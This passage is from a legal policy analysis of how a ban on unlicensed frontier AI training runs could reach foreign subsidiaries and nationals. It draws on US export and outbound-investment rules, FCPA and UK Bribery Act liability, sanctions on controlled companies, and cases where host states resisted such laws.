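Under the rule, a data centre that already owns the chips also needs a licence if it starts serving such clients above the limit, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. This applies to operators of any nationality, even those that had no part in importing the chips (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Data centres that already served these clients have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain licences.

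A rule of the same design could prohibit the use of American-controlled chips in any unlicensed frontier run. It would cover an Emirati subsidiary, its French engineers and the cloud company, whether or not they were US persons. Other governments may see the rule as an attempt to govern business on their territory through a product they have already bought.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act authorises every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited much of this business. A lawyer's article in National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), mocks this as the discovery of a ban that nobody had noticed for three years. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have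 an obvious defence, and a court may eventually have to decide.

Enforcement of chip controls abroad has been slow. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents spent months investigating, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *New York Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, during a public scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. A frontier training run could finish long before an investigation of that length did.

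### The outbound investment rule

Americans can make a foreign training run possible just by funding it. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury Department has regulated some investments by US persons in Chinese companies, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, under Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The AI provisions bar US persons from investing in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Above 10²³ operations, they may usually invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Some uses trigger the rules whatever the model's size. For example, the ban covers models made only for military purposes or mass surveillance, and investors must give notice for models intended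 for hacking tools or controlling robots.

This is one of the few American rules in force that attach a legal duty to the amount of computing used in a foreign training run. It shows that a law can describe such a run precisely enough for lawyers to apply. Its practical weakness is that an investor must find out how much computing a foreign company has used or plans to use, and the company may not want to say. The rule requires a reasonable inquiry before the deal and allows for some wrong answers.

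Part 850 also covers foreign subsidiaries indirectly, through their US parents. A US parent must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a foreign entity it controls from making any investment that would be illegal for the parent. Control generally means more than half of the votes, or a managing role in a fund. Treasury considers measures such as binding agreements, internal controls and staff training when it judges whether the parent did enough. If the subsidiary invests anyway, the government can pursue the parent in the United States. Sanctions law sometimes binds the foreign subsidiary directly.

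A separate provision bars Americans at foreign investment firms from knowingly directing a deal that they could not legally make themselves. An American partner at a London fund can avoid liability by recusing herself, and the fund can go ahead with the deal. A training ban with the same exception would let an American manager step aside while her foreign colleagues carried out the run. That would be much harder to accept for a dangerous model than for a share purchase.

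The rule's first well-known test came in 2025, when the Treasury reportedly asked the venture capital firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. Manus built its product mainly on other developers' models, so it was doubtful whether it counted as developing a covered AI system. A threshold based on training does not cover such companies. The Treasury does not appear to have publicly penalized anyone under Part 850 yet.

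Congress gave the programme a permanent statutory basis in December 2025, in the annual defence act. Before that, it relied on a presidential order under emergency powers, which a later president could have revoked. The new law, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, adds countries including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and technologies including hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations. As of December 2026, the original regulations still appear to apply, and the new ones could change the thresholds.

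### An unlicensed run in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an Emirati company with no Chinese owners or clients trains a model with 10²⁶ operations for commercial use. The United States has banned unlicensed training at home but has not addressed conduct abroad. An American engineer works on the run, an American cloud company rents out the chips and an American fund buys shares. The table shows how far existing rules would restrain the engineer, the cloud company and the fund.

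| Rule | Engineer | Cloud company | Investor | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.6 | Free to work unless she knows the run may assist a listed weapons use, or BIS notifies her | Same | Same, because financing can be support | In force |
| May 2025 guidance | No restriction, as the client is Emirati | Same | Same | Apparently still in effect |
| Control on model weights | Would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, but not to train | Would have needed one only if it exported the weights | No restriction | Never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 |
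| Section 744.24 | No restriction | No restriction without clients from China, Macau or an embargoed country | No restriction | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Part 850 | No restriction, as a job is not an investment | Ordinary rental is not an investment | No restriction, as the company is not Chinese | Apparently in force; new rules due by March 2027 |

Each rule would restrict more if the Emirati company had a Chinese parent. The engineer would have to check what the model was for, the cloud company would probably need a licence, and the fund's investment would be illegal, because Part 850 counts a company as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. American law already restricts all three kinds of help when the foreign project belongs to a designated rival. A training ban would have to do the same for projects in friendly countries, where American companies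 have far more staff and money.

Chip licences are the strongest tool the United States already has for influencing the Emirati run. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies. The Commerce Department could make each new licence conditional on a promise not to host unlicensed frontier training. It would have less power over chips already installed in Abu Dhabi, unless it copied the provision that treats a change of use as a new transfer.

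The UAE could look for chips elsewhere, most obviously from China's Huawei, but BIS has tried to discourage this too. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, because Huawei may have relied on American technology to make them. An American engineer who trained a model on Ascend chips might therefore break the law by using the chips, even though no rule forbade the training itself.

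## Can a national law bind a company's foreign subsidiaries?

A state can bind a foreign subsidiary directly, but most prefer not to. Because international law normally treats a company formed in Abu Dhabi as Emirati, anti-bribery laws mostly punish the parent company or the individual nationals involved. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, however, cover the subsidiary itself, and close allies have complained about this for decades. A training ban would probably work best if it made parent companies responsible for preventing unlicensed training runs and punished nationals who took part.

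### Which state does a company belong to?

The leading case is *Barcelona Traction* (International Court of Justice, 1970), which concerned a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sought compensation from Spain for the company's Belgian shareholders. The judges rejected the claim because any wrong was done to the company, which was Canadian. They wrote that, under the traditional rule, a company belongs to the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office.

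*Barcelona Traction* concerned which state may bring a claim when a government mistreats a company, and did not decide which state may regulate the company. Governments nevertheless cite it in arguments about jurisdiction, as the European Community did in its 1982 protest against American controls on exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

A state that wanted to look past the place of formation could rely on parts of the judgment. The judges found that no single test of a company's "genuine connection" with a state was generally accepted. They also stressed that Barcelona Traction had kept its registered office, accounts and share registers in Canada for over 50 years. A subsidiary that a developer formed in Abu Dhabi last month would have no such history. The judges also accepted that courts sometimes look behind a company to its owners, for example "to prevent the evasion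 of legal requirements or of obligations", and said international law allows this too, but only in special circumstances.

In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission proposed an exception to the traditional rule that a company belongs to the state where it was formed. A company would belong to another state if that state's nationals controlled it, its management and financial control were both there, and it had no substantial business where it was formed. Enabulele and Ewere (2013) argue against the proposal in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*. Even if states accepted it, an American company's Emirati subsidiary would count as American only if it were a shell run from an office in, say, San Francisco. A subsidiary operating a data centre in Abu Dhabi has substantial business there and would remain Emirati.

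Under the American Law Institute's 1987 Restatement, a state may not ordinarily regulate a foreign company just because the state's nationals own it. The state may do so in exceptional cases, if the rule is essential to a major national interest and would fail unless it covered subsidiaries. There is a good argument that a training ban meets both conditions, though a conflict with the host state's policy would count against applying it to subsidiaries.

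### Whom the American bribery law covers

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that more than 400 American companies had paid bribes abroad. According to the Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, which it publishes with the SEC, the bribery offence applies to:

- "issuers", meaning companies of any nationality whose shares trade on an American exchange or that must file reports with the SEC
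- "domestic concerns", meaning American citizens, nationals and residents, and companies that are organised or have their main place of business in the United States
- anyone else who does something to further a bribe while on American territory

The law also covers the officers, employees and agents of issuers and domestic concerns, whatever their nationality. At the end of 2015, 923 foreign companies were registered with the SEC. A training ban that copied the word "issuer" would therefore cover an Emirati developer that sold its shares in New York, even if it employed no Americans.

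Prosecutors under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act originally had to show that someone had used interstate commerce, for instance by sending an email or bank transfer through the United States. In 1998 Congress removed that requirement for American companies and people acting wholly abroad. An American who bribes an official in Jakarta with cash now commits the offence even if no money or message passes through the United States. Congress could use almost the same wording to cover an American engineer in Abu Dhabi who trains a frontier model without a licence.

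A foreign subsidiary often falls outside all of these groups because it was formed abroad, acts abroad, and seldom has its own shares traded in New York. Congress left this gap on purpose. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Hoskins* (2018) quotes the 1977 conference report, in which lawmakers cited the "inherent jurisdictional, enforcement, and diplomatic difficulties" of covering subsidiaries directly. They wrote instead that a parent would be liable for bribing officials through a subsidiary, as would any American citizen or resident who bribed officials while working on the subsidiary's affairs.

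Buying a foreign company does not make the buyer liable for earlier conduct that American law did not reach. In a Department of Justice example, an American company acquires a foreign one, finds past bribes and stops them. The American company is not liable for those bribes, but it would be if the payments continued. Under a training ban with the same rule, an American company could wait until an Emirati developer had finished its run, then buy the developer and its model. To prevent this, Congress would need a separate rule against acquiring models from unlicensed runs.

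### When the parent answers for the subsidiary

Under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), a parent company is liable for a subsidiary's bribe if the parent took part in the bribery, or "under traditional agency principles", as Urgenson, Stuckwisch and Cannon (2012) explain in *FCPA Anti-Bribery Liability for a Subsidiary's Conduct*. An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. If the subsidiary is the parent's agent, the parent may be liable for bribes that its managers never knew about.

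The scope of this theory is disputed. According to Mondaq's *Second Edition of the DOJ/SEC FCPA Resource Guide*, the older view was that a parent was liable only if it had "authorized, directed, or controlled" the illegal act. The first edition of the government's guide added the broader agency theory in 2012. A senior official seemed to retreat from it in December 2019, but the second edition kept it the following year. Courts have seldom had to choose between the two views because companies usually settle.

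In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's actions merely because it controls the subsidiary through its shares and directors. It also recognised that a director of both companies may be acting only for the subsidiary. An American executive on the board of an Emirati subsidiary could claim to have approved a training run in that role alone. Prosecutors would look for evidence of closer control, such as parent staff choosing the training data or deciding when to restart the run.

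The FCPA's accounting rules avoid much of this argument. *Liability of U.S. Companies for Alleged Bribery By Foreign Subsidiaries* (Wolff and Lieberthal, 2005) describes them as the other way to prosecute an American parent. An issuer must keep accurate books and adequate internal controls, and its books include those of the subsidiaries in its group accounts. If it owns half of a company or less, it need only make a good-faith effort to have that company adopt proper controls. Recording a bribe as a consulting fee breaks the rules however small the payment, even when prosecutors cannot prove every part of the bribery offence.

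A training ban could use records in the same way, by requiring parent companies to report the computing that every company in their group uses for training. A parent that hid a large run would commit an offence at home, and prosecutors would not have to show who had ordered the run. Unlike the FCPA's accounting rules, which apply only to issuers, the rule would have to cover private companies too.

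### The limit in the *Hoskins* case

Alstom, a French engineering group, wanted a $118 million contract for a coal-fired power station in Indonesia. Its American subsidiary in Connecticut hired two consultants to bribe Indonesian officials. Lawrence Hoskins, a British citizen, worked in Paris for another Alstom company and helped approve the consultants. He emailed and phoned colleagues in the United States but did not travel there while working on the scheme.

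In *United States of America v. Pierucci (Hoskins)* (2018), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that prosecutors could not use a conspiracy charge against Hoskins, a foreigner, if the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) itself did not cover him. Conspiracy law normally allows such charges. For example, a getaway driver is guilty of bank robbery even if he never enters the bank. But the judges concluded that Congress had listed the FCPA's possible defendants with "surgical precision" and meant to leave others out. The opinion spent 24 pages on the law's legislative history, according to the Congressional Research Service. Judge Lynch agreed with the result but thought the case close, and he pointed out in a separate opinion that the general conspiracy statutes, read alone, would make Hoskins guilty.

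Prosecutors then argued that Hoskins was an agent of the Connecticut company. A jury convicted him in 2019, but the trial judge set aside the bribery convictions. The Second Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022). The American managers had given Hoskins instructions, which he followed, but they had not hired him, could not dismiss him and had no say in his pay. The majority held that he had supported the American company but was not under its control.

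*Ex-Alstom Exec's 2nd FCPA Acquittal Limits Agency Theories* (2022) calls this a significant burden of proof for the government. MLex's *Hoskins decision puts US compliance with OECD anti-bribery convention deeper in jeopardy* reports that Judge Lohier, dissenting in part, objected that it made little sense to be able to prosecute minor participants at foreign affiliates while more important ones went free. The ruling binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. According to the Department of Justice, at least one trial court elsewhere has rejected the 2018 reasoning on conspiracy.

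If a training ban copied the FCPA's list, a French engineer working in Abu Dhabi would be covered if the California parent employed her, but if its Emirati subsidiary did, prosecutors would have to prove that the parent controlled her work. A developer could therefore reduce its engineers' exposure by employing them through the subsidiary. The subsidiary itself would be easier to treat as an agent than Hoskins was, because a parent can usually replace its subsidiary's directors, while the Connecticut company was a sister company that owned no part of Hoskins's employer.

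Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the ban also covers anyone who conspires with an American company or helps it break the law. Foreigners who have never visited the United States could then raise a due process defence.

Hoskins still received 15 months in prison for money laundering. The jury also convicted him of that crime because payments for the scheme had gone from Connecticut to a consultant in Maryland and on to Indonesia. Congress could add unlicensed training to the list of crimes that can be the basis for a money laundering charge, and prosecutors could then charge people who sent money from the United States to support a covered company's run. However, the Hoskins case took more than six years to go from indictment to trial.

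### Companies that Americans own or control

American sanctions on Cuba apply to the foreign subsidiary itself. The Treasury's Cuban Assets Control Regulations, which date from 1963, define a "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" to include any company, wherever formed, that American citizens, residents or companies own or control. The definition sets no minimum ownership percentage. A German company that Americans own or control must therefore obey the embargo in Germany.

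The US Treasury can fine the subsidiary directly. Illinois Tool Works, an American manufacturer, bought the German chemicals company AppliChem in 2012 and told AppliChem's managers to stop selling to Cuba. The managers kept selling there through an outside logistics company. In 2019 the Treasury fined AppliChem about $5.5 million for 304 violations.

Congress extended the sanctions on Iran to foreign subsidiaries in 2012 and defined control more precisely. An American person owns or controls a foreign company if it:

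- holds at least 50 per cent of the company's shares by vote or value
- holds a majority of the seats on its board, or
- otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions

Under this definition, an equal joint venture between an American and an Emirati developer would count as American-controlled. So might one in which the American side held 40 per cent but chose the chief engineer. A company that only rented chips or licensed software to the venture would not control it, even if the training run depended on its help.

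The Iran rule forbids the subsidiary to do the business, but the civil penalty falls on the American parent. Kollmorgen, a Virginia company, bought a Turkish business called Elsim in 2013, told it to stop working in Iran, trained its staff and set up a hotline. Elsim's management sent technicians to Iran anyway and had them record the trips as holidays. Kollmorgen discovered this, reported it and paid only $13,381 in 2019. The Treasury also put the Turkish manager responsible on a sanctions list, which cut him off from business with Americans.

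Both companies' managers disobeyed an explicit instruction from their owner. Local managers could do the same with a training run if the host government strongly supported them. A parent's best protection would be physical or technical control, such as the ability to shut off the cluster remotely.

A parent can also comply by selling or cutting ties with the subsidiary. The 2012 law did not penalize American companies that did so by February 2013. That suits a trade embargo, because the American owner no longer profits. But under a training ban, a sale would leave the same engineers with the same chips and a new owner whom the United States could not punish. Legislators would have to make the parent remove the model weights and code, and perhaps the chips, before selling.

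The control test, which applies a country's law to foreign companies that its nationals control, causes the most friction because it regulates what a company formed in another country does there. American allies, for example, passed blocking statutes against the US sanctions on Cuba. Most American sanctions, including most of those on Russia, do not bind foreign subsidiaries simply because they have American parents.

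### A duty to prevent the offence

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 instead makes the parent responsible for failing to prevent bribery. Under section 7, a commercial organisation commits an offence if a person "associated" with it bribes someone to win business or an advantage for it. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the organisation, which can include an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. The organisation has a defence if it can show it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that its directors knew about the bribe.

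The associated person need not have any connection with Britain, but the organisation must either be formed under British law or carry on part of its business there. An American developer with a London research office could therefore come under a British training ban of this kind if its Emirati subsidiary started an unlicensed run. The American government might object to that more strongly than the UAE would.

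The first company convicted under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act after a Serious Fraud Office investigation was Sweett Group, a British construction consultancy. One of its subsidiaries had paid an Emirati insurance executive to win work on a hotel in Abu Dhabi. Sweett pleaded guilty in 2015 and paid £2.25 million in total. The court did not need to treat the subsidiary as British, because the crime was the British parent's own failure to prevent the bribery.

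Parliament has since used the same design for the offences of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion, created in 2017, and failing to prevent fraud, which has applied to large organisations since September 2025. The American rule on investments in Chinese technology puts a comparable duty on parent companies.

A British training offence of this kind would fill a gap in ControlAI's draft bill, under which a London board might commit no crime by approving a subsidiary's unlicensed training run in the UAE. The offence would have to treat the run as wrongful even though the subsidiary had broken no British or Emirati law. The Bribery Act does this for bribery by covering acts that would be offences if the associated person had the required link with Britain.

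The duty has two weaknesses. Section 7 requires the subsidiary to have acted for the parent's benefit, and a subsidiary that trained a model for the Emirati government might have acted mainly for itself. The defence could also excuse a parent after a dangerous run if its procedures had been sound. Occasional failures to prevent bribery are tolerable because each bribe does limited damage. A legislature that thought one training run could be catastrophic might remove the defence above a high compute threshold, or require the parent to keep technical control of the chips.

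### Nationals who approve or direct the work

The FCPA directly covers the American chief executive of an Emirati subsidiary, but not the subsidiary itself. She may be liable for approving a bribe that her Emirati deputy pays. Prosecutors would have to show that she knew what the payment was for, but would not have to prove anything about the corporate structure.

American sanctions go further and usually forbid US persons to approve, finance or facilitate a foreigner's transaction that they could not legally carry out themselves. Multinational companies often respond by keeping their American managers out of the decision. This practice would weaken a training ban in the same way as the recusal exception in the investment rule.

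Under section 14 of Britain's Bribery Act, a director or other senior manager who consents to or connives in the company's bribery also commits the offence, if she is British or has another listed tie to the country. Section 14 doesn't apply to the section 7 duty to prevent bribery, so a director cannot go to prison merely because her company's procedures were inadequate.

Personal liability has an advantage over fines because an engineer must serve a prison sentence herself, while a company may treat a fine as a cost and an investor might accept a large one in exchange for a frontier model. But a company can weaken this deterrent by replacing American managers with people of other nationalities.

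### How the four approaches compare

The last column of the table is inferred from disputes over bribery and sanctions laws, because no state has applied any of these approaches to frontier training.

| Approach | Who is covered | What the government must show | Friction with the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent liable through agency or accounts (FCPA) | American parent; foreign companies listed in the United States | Control over the subsidiary, participation, or false records | Low, unless the company is foreign |
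| Subsidiary bound directly (Cuba and Iran) | Foreign companies that Americans own or control | Ownership or control, and the forbidden act | High |
| Duty to prevent (UK Bribery Act) | British companies; foreign ones doing business in Britain | The act, by someone serving the company; the company must then prove its procedures | Low for a British parent, higher for a foreign one |
| Individual nationals | Citizens, and often residents, at any company | That the person knowingly took part or approved | Low to moderate |

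A state can collect a fine only from assets it can reach, and most of those belong to the parent, so binding the subsidiary directly is weaker in practice than it looks on paper, where it seems the strongest option. The United States would gain little by fining an Emirati company whose money and machines were all in Abu Dhabi. The direct rule matters more when the subsidiary has its own American customers or suppliers, or when the parent did everything it reasonably could to prevent the training and the subsidiary went ahead anyway. In the second case, a law that only required the parent to try to prevent the training would punish nobody.

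A sensible design would put the main duty on the parent company, make nationals personally liable, and keep direct control of subsidiaries as a fallback. The host state would have less to object to, because the law would regulate only the home state's companies and nationals.

### How one country's rule became a shared one

For two decades American companies complained that they lost contracts to foreign rivals who could bribe freely. In some countries, including Germany, companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. Congress kept the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) and in 1988 asked the president to negotiate an agreement with other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The members signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and it came into force in February 1999.

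The OECD Convention requires each member to punish the bribery of foreign officials and to make companies liable for it. The weapons treaties' clauses on conduct abroad don't include company liability. A country whose law doesn't recognise corporate crime may use civil or administrative penalties instead. The duty to cover nationals abroad is weaker than in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that can already prosecute its nationals for crimes abroad must extend that power to bribery on the same principles, but other members need not create it.

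The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention does not require members to bind foreign subsidiaries. A 2009 OECD recommendation asks them to ensure that a company cannot escape responsibility by bribing through related companies. Members chose their own methods. Britain uses section 7 of its Bribery Act, while France passed a 2016 law requiring large companies to run anti-corruption programmes. An agreement on AI training could likewise set the required result and let members choose between parent liability and a control test.

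Officials from every party to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention meet four times a year. Teams from other countries review each party's laws and cases in repeated rounds and publish the results. These reviews have led to changes in some laws. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The OECD's reviewers criticised the decision and Britain's outdated bribery laws, and Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010.

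By June 2020 the Convention had 44 members, and Romania and Croatia have joined since. Enforcement has varied widely among members. An OECD study in 2014 found that only 17 of the 41 members at the time had concluded a foreign bribery case. The United States had punished people or companies over 128 bribery schemes, and Germany, the next highest, over 26. In 2022 Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, rated only two of 47 countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers.

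When other governments did little about bribery abroad by their own companies, the United States often prosecuted those companies itself. Alstom's French parent company pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking the accounting rules of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and paid $772 million, after France had taken little action against it. American enforcement gave foreign companies a reason to avoid bribery even if their own governments were passive. An agreement on AI training might also depend on one or two active members, and enforcement would weaken if they lost interest.

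### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to review its existing FCPA cases and to open no new ones for 180 days unless the attorney general made an exception. He argued that excessive enforcement hurt American companies competing abroad. The OECD Convention bars "considerations of national economic interest" from influencing investigations and prosecutions, but the only real sanction for a member that ignores this is criticism from the others.

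In April prosecutors dropped their case against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company, shortly before trial. They had accused the men of authorising a bribe of about $2 million for a planning permit in India. It was a typical case of nationals approving an illegal payment abroad, and a training ban would also have to cover nationals who approve illegal training there.

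New guidelines on 9 June ended the pause. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to concentrate on bribery that involved drug cartels, denied American companies fair access to business or threatened national security. He also told them to focus on serious misconduct by individuals, and required a senior official to approve each new case.

Enforcement then resumed on a smaller scale. In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual over bribes that its Indian subsidiary had paid, and the company gave up about $4.7 million in profits. In November a Guatemalan subsidiary of the telecommunications company Millicom agreed to pay about $118 million. Britain, France and Switzerland had meanwhile set up a joint anti-corruption task force in March, and California's attorney general had warned companies that bribes paid abroad could still break state law.

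A president who thought a training ban was helping foreign rivals could likewise stop enforcing it against American companies' subsidiaries without Congress changing the law. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring an FCPA bribery charge and six to bring an accounting charge, and a court can add up to three years while they wait for foreign evidence. A later government could therefore still prosecute bribes that companies paid during the pause. It could also prosecute an unlicensed training run, but the developer would already have the model.

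## What happens when the host state refuses to help?

A host state can order a company to continue work that its home state has forbidden, and the home state then has no lawful way to stop the work itself. France did this in 1965 and 1982, and the United States dropped the matter both times. The home state can still pressure people and companies that want something from it, which would probably deter most engineers and nearly every listed company from joining an unlicensed training run. Pressure would be much less likely to deter a laboratory that the host government funds and protects, unless the laboratory depends on foreign chips.

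### The Fruehauf trailers

In the 1960s the United States banned nearly all trade with China, and applied the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. One was Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker owned two-thirds by its American parent and one-third by French investors. It had agreed to build 60 trailers for the French lorry maker Berliet, which planned to export them to China. *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation* (Corcoran, 1968) reports that the US Treasury apparently contacted the American parent, and the parent told the subsidiary to cancel the order.

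The French directors went to court after their president, Raoul Massardy, resigned over the order. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the commercial court found that Berliet bought 40 per cent of the company's exports, that cancelling the contract could cost more than five million francs in damages, and that more than 600 French workers would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. The American directors objected that a court had no right to overrule the majority owners. The court nevertheless appointed an administrator to run the company and complete the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision in May 1965.

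The French court used company law to take control of the subsidiary away from its owners, so the parent could no longer comply with American law. The court therefore did not need to decide how far that law could reach. Corcoran found no sign that anyone in the United States tried to prosecute the parent or its officers, although the sale clearly broke the rules. A prosecutor would have had to prove a "wilful" violation by people whom a foreign court had just removed from control. An Emirati court could likewise take away an American developer's control of a data centre that it owned jointly with local investors.

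Most companies obeyed quietly, though, and such cases rarely reached a court. The Treasury dealt only with American parents, so Canadian subsidiaries never had to apply to it directly. Corcoran infers that Canadian political leaders knew little about the rules until a case involving Ford became public in early 1958, although the Treasury had been applying them to Canadian companies for years. In December 1969 Washington licensed much of the subsidiaries' trade with China, but it did not give up its claim to jurisdiction over them, as Corcoran pointed out in a sequel, *The Trading with the Enemy Act*.

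### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's government declared martial law to suppress the Solidarity movement. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and cut off American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments disliked the cutoff but did not call it illegal, according to a report on multinational companies for the Institut de Droit International (1993), an association of international lawyers.

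They reacted very differently in June 1982, when Reagan extended the ban to equipment that American-owned companies made in Europe and to European companies that used American technology under licence, even if they had signed the licence before the crisis. The European Community said the extension violated international law. Britain ordered four companies to deliver their turbines. France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, the wholly owned subsidiary of an American oil-equipment company, and threatened criminal penalties if it did not finish its compressors.

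A Dutch court dealt with the legal question directly. Sensor Nederland, a subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations. The delivery terms named the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. Sensor then said American orders prevented it from delivering.

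In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the District Court at The Hague ordered Sensor to perform the contract. It held that a company formed under Dutch law and doing business in the Netherlands was not American, whoever owned its shares. It also found that exports from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would not directly harm the United States. A developer's Emirati subsidiary would have the same argument about nationality. The United States would have a stronger argument about harm than it had in *Sensor*, because a model that escaped control could do damage anywhere, but a judge in the host state might think the danger speculative.

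The Commerce Department punished Dresser France and several European companies by barring them from American exports. It rejected Dresser's argument that France had left it no choice. A federal judge had some doubts about the penalty but refused to suspend it. The penalties were still in force when Reagan gave up the policy in November 1982, and the department then revoked them. By then, American allies had been raising the pipeline first in meetings with the Secretary of State, and American business and both houses of Congress had turned against the sanctions.

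The Institut de Droit International report concludes that the extension failed because the United States was imposing its foreign policy on states that had judged the same events differently. Its rapporteur thought that a tax or a reporting requirement on Dresser France would have caused no such conflict. A home state could therefore expect less resistance to a rule that made subsidiaries report their training compute than to one that made them stop training. But a government that believed a training run might be catastrophic would probably accept more diplomatic trouble than Reagan did to block compressor sales.

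### Laws that forbid obedience

Governments have since written their objections into general laws. The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies, including the EU subsidiaries of American ones, to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. EU courts cannot enforce judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the foreign law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply. In 2018 the Commission added to the annex the Iran sanctions that President Trump had revived.

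The main judgment on the blocking statute is *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In November 2018, days after the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list, Telekom cancelled the contracts without giving a reason. Its parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

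The European Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may still end a contract without explanation. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the listed sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a court can annul the cancellation, unless this would harm the company out of proportion to the statute's purpose. The judges said it would also matter whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption.

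The blocking statute has not kept European business in Iran. Total, the French oil company, abandoned a large gas project there in 2018 because it feared losing American finance. An American training ban would come under the statute only if the Commission added it to the annex. The EU would have little reason to do that if its member states had joined the same agreement.

China's rules are broader. Voetelink (2022) calls the United States the most active state in applying export controls to foreigners abroad, and China has been its main target. In January 2021 China's commerce ministry issued rules requiring Chinese companies to report foreign laws that stop their normal business with third countries. The ministry may then forbid compliance, and a Chinese company that loses money because someone else complied may sue. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids anyone to help carry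 out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets officials freeze assets and refuse visas.

The State Council, China's cabinet, added detailed regulations in March 2025 and reportedly issued another set in April 2026, on foreign laws it considers overreaching. The next month the commerce ministry reportedly used its 2021 powers for the first time, telling companies to ignore American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. If the ministry issued a similar order about an American training ban, an American company that shut down its Shanghai subsidiary's training run could be sued in China for obeying American law. The UAE could copy these rules, but companies would find it easier to give up the Emirati market than the Chinese one.

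### When a foreign government compelled the conduct

A defendant who would have to break foreign law to obey American law can ask an American court to excuse her. The American Law Institute's 2018 Restatement says that judges may excuse a violation, or reduce the penalty, if the defendant would probably have been severely punished for disobeying the foreign law and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The defence's successes have mostly been in antitrust cases. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware accepted it from companies that had refused to supply Venezuelan oil to an American refiner because Venezuela forbade the sales. In 2021 the federal appeals court in New York threw out a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese vitamin C exporters, after concluding that Chinese law had required them to fix prices.

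In most imaginable training cases, prosecutors can simply reply that the host state allowed the work but did not require it. In a 2001 case about sales to Cuba, a federal court in Philadelphia similarly reasoned that Canadian and British blocking laws did not excuse the defendants, because those laws did not force anyone to sell to Cuba. An engineer in Abu Dhabi who could have resigned would have no better defence.

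France's order did compel Dresser. But if American courts excused every company that had received such an order, a host state could defeat the training ban by issuing one, perhaps at the company's own request. A company that had arranged to be compelled would fail the good-faith requirement and so would not be excused. An engineer whom the host state had forbidden to leave a national project would have a much stronger case for leniency.

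### Arrest and extradition

American agents could not arrest the engineer in Abu Dhabi themselves, so the United States would have to ask the UAE to hand her over. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and the Emirati constitution forbids extraditing citizens. If she had become an Emirati citizen, she would be safe from extradition for as long as she stayed in the UAE.

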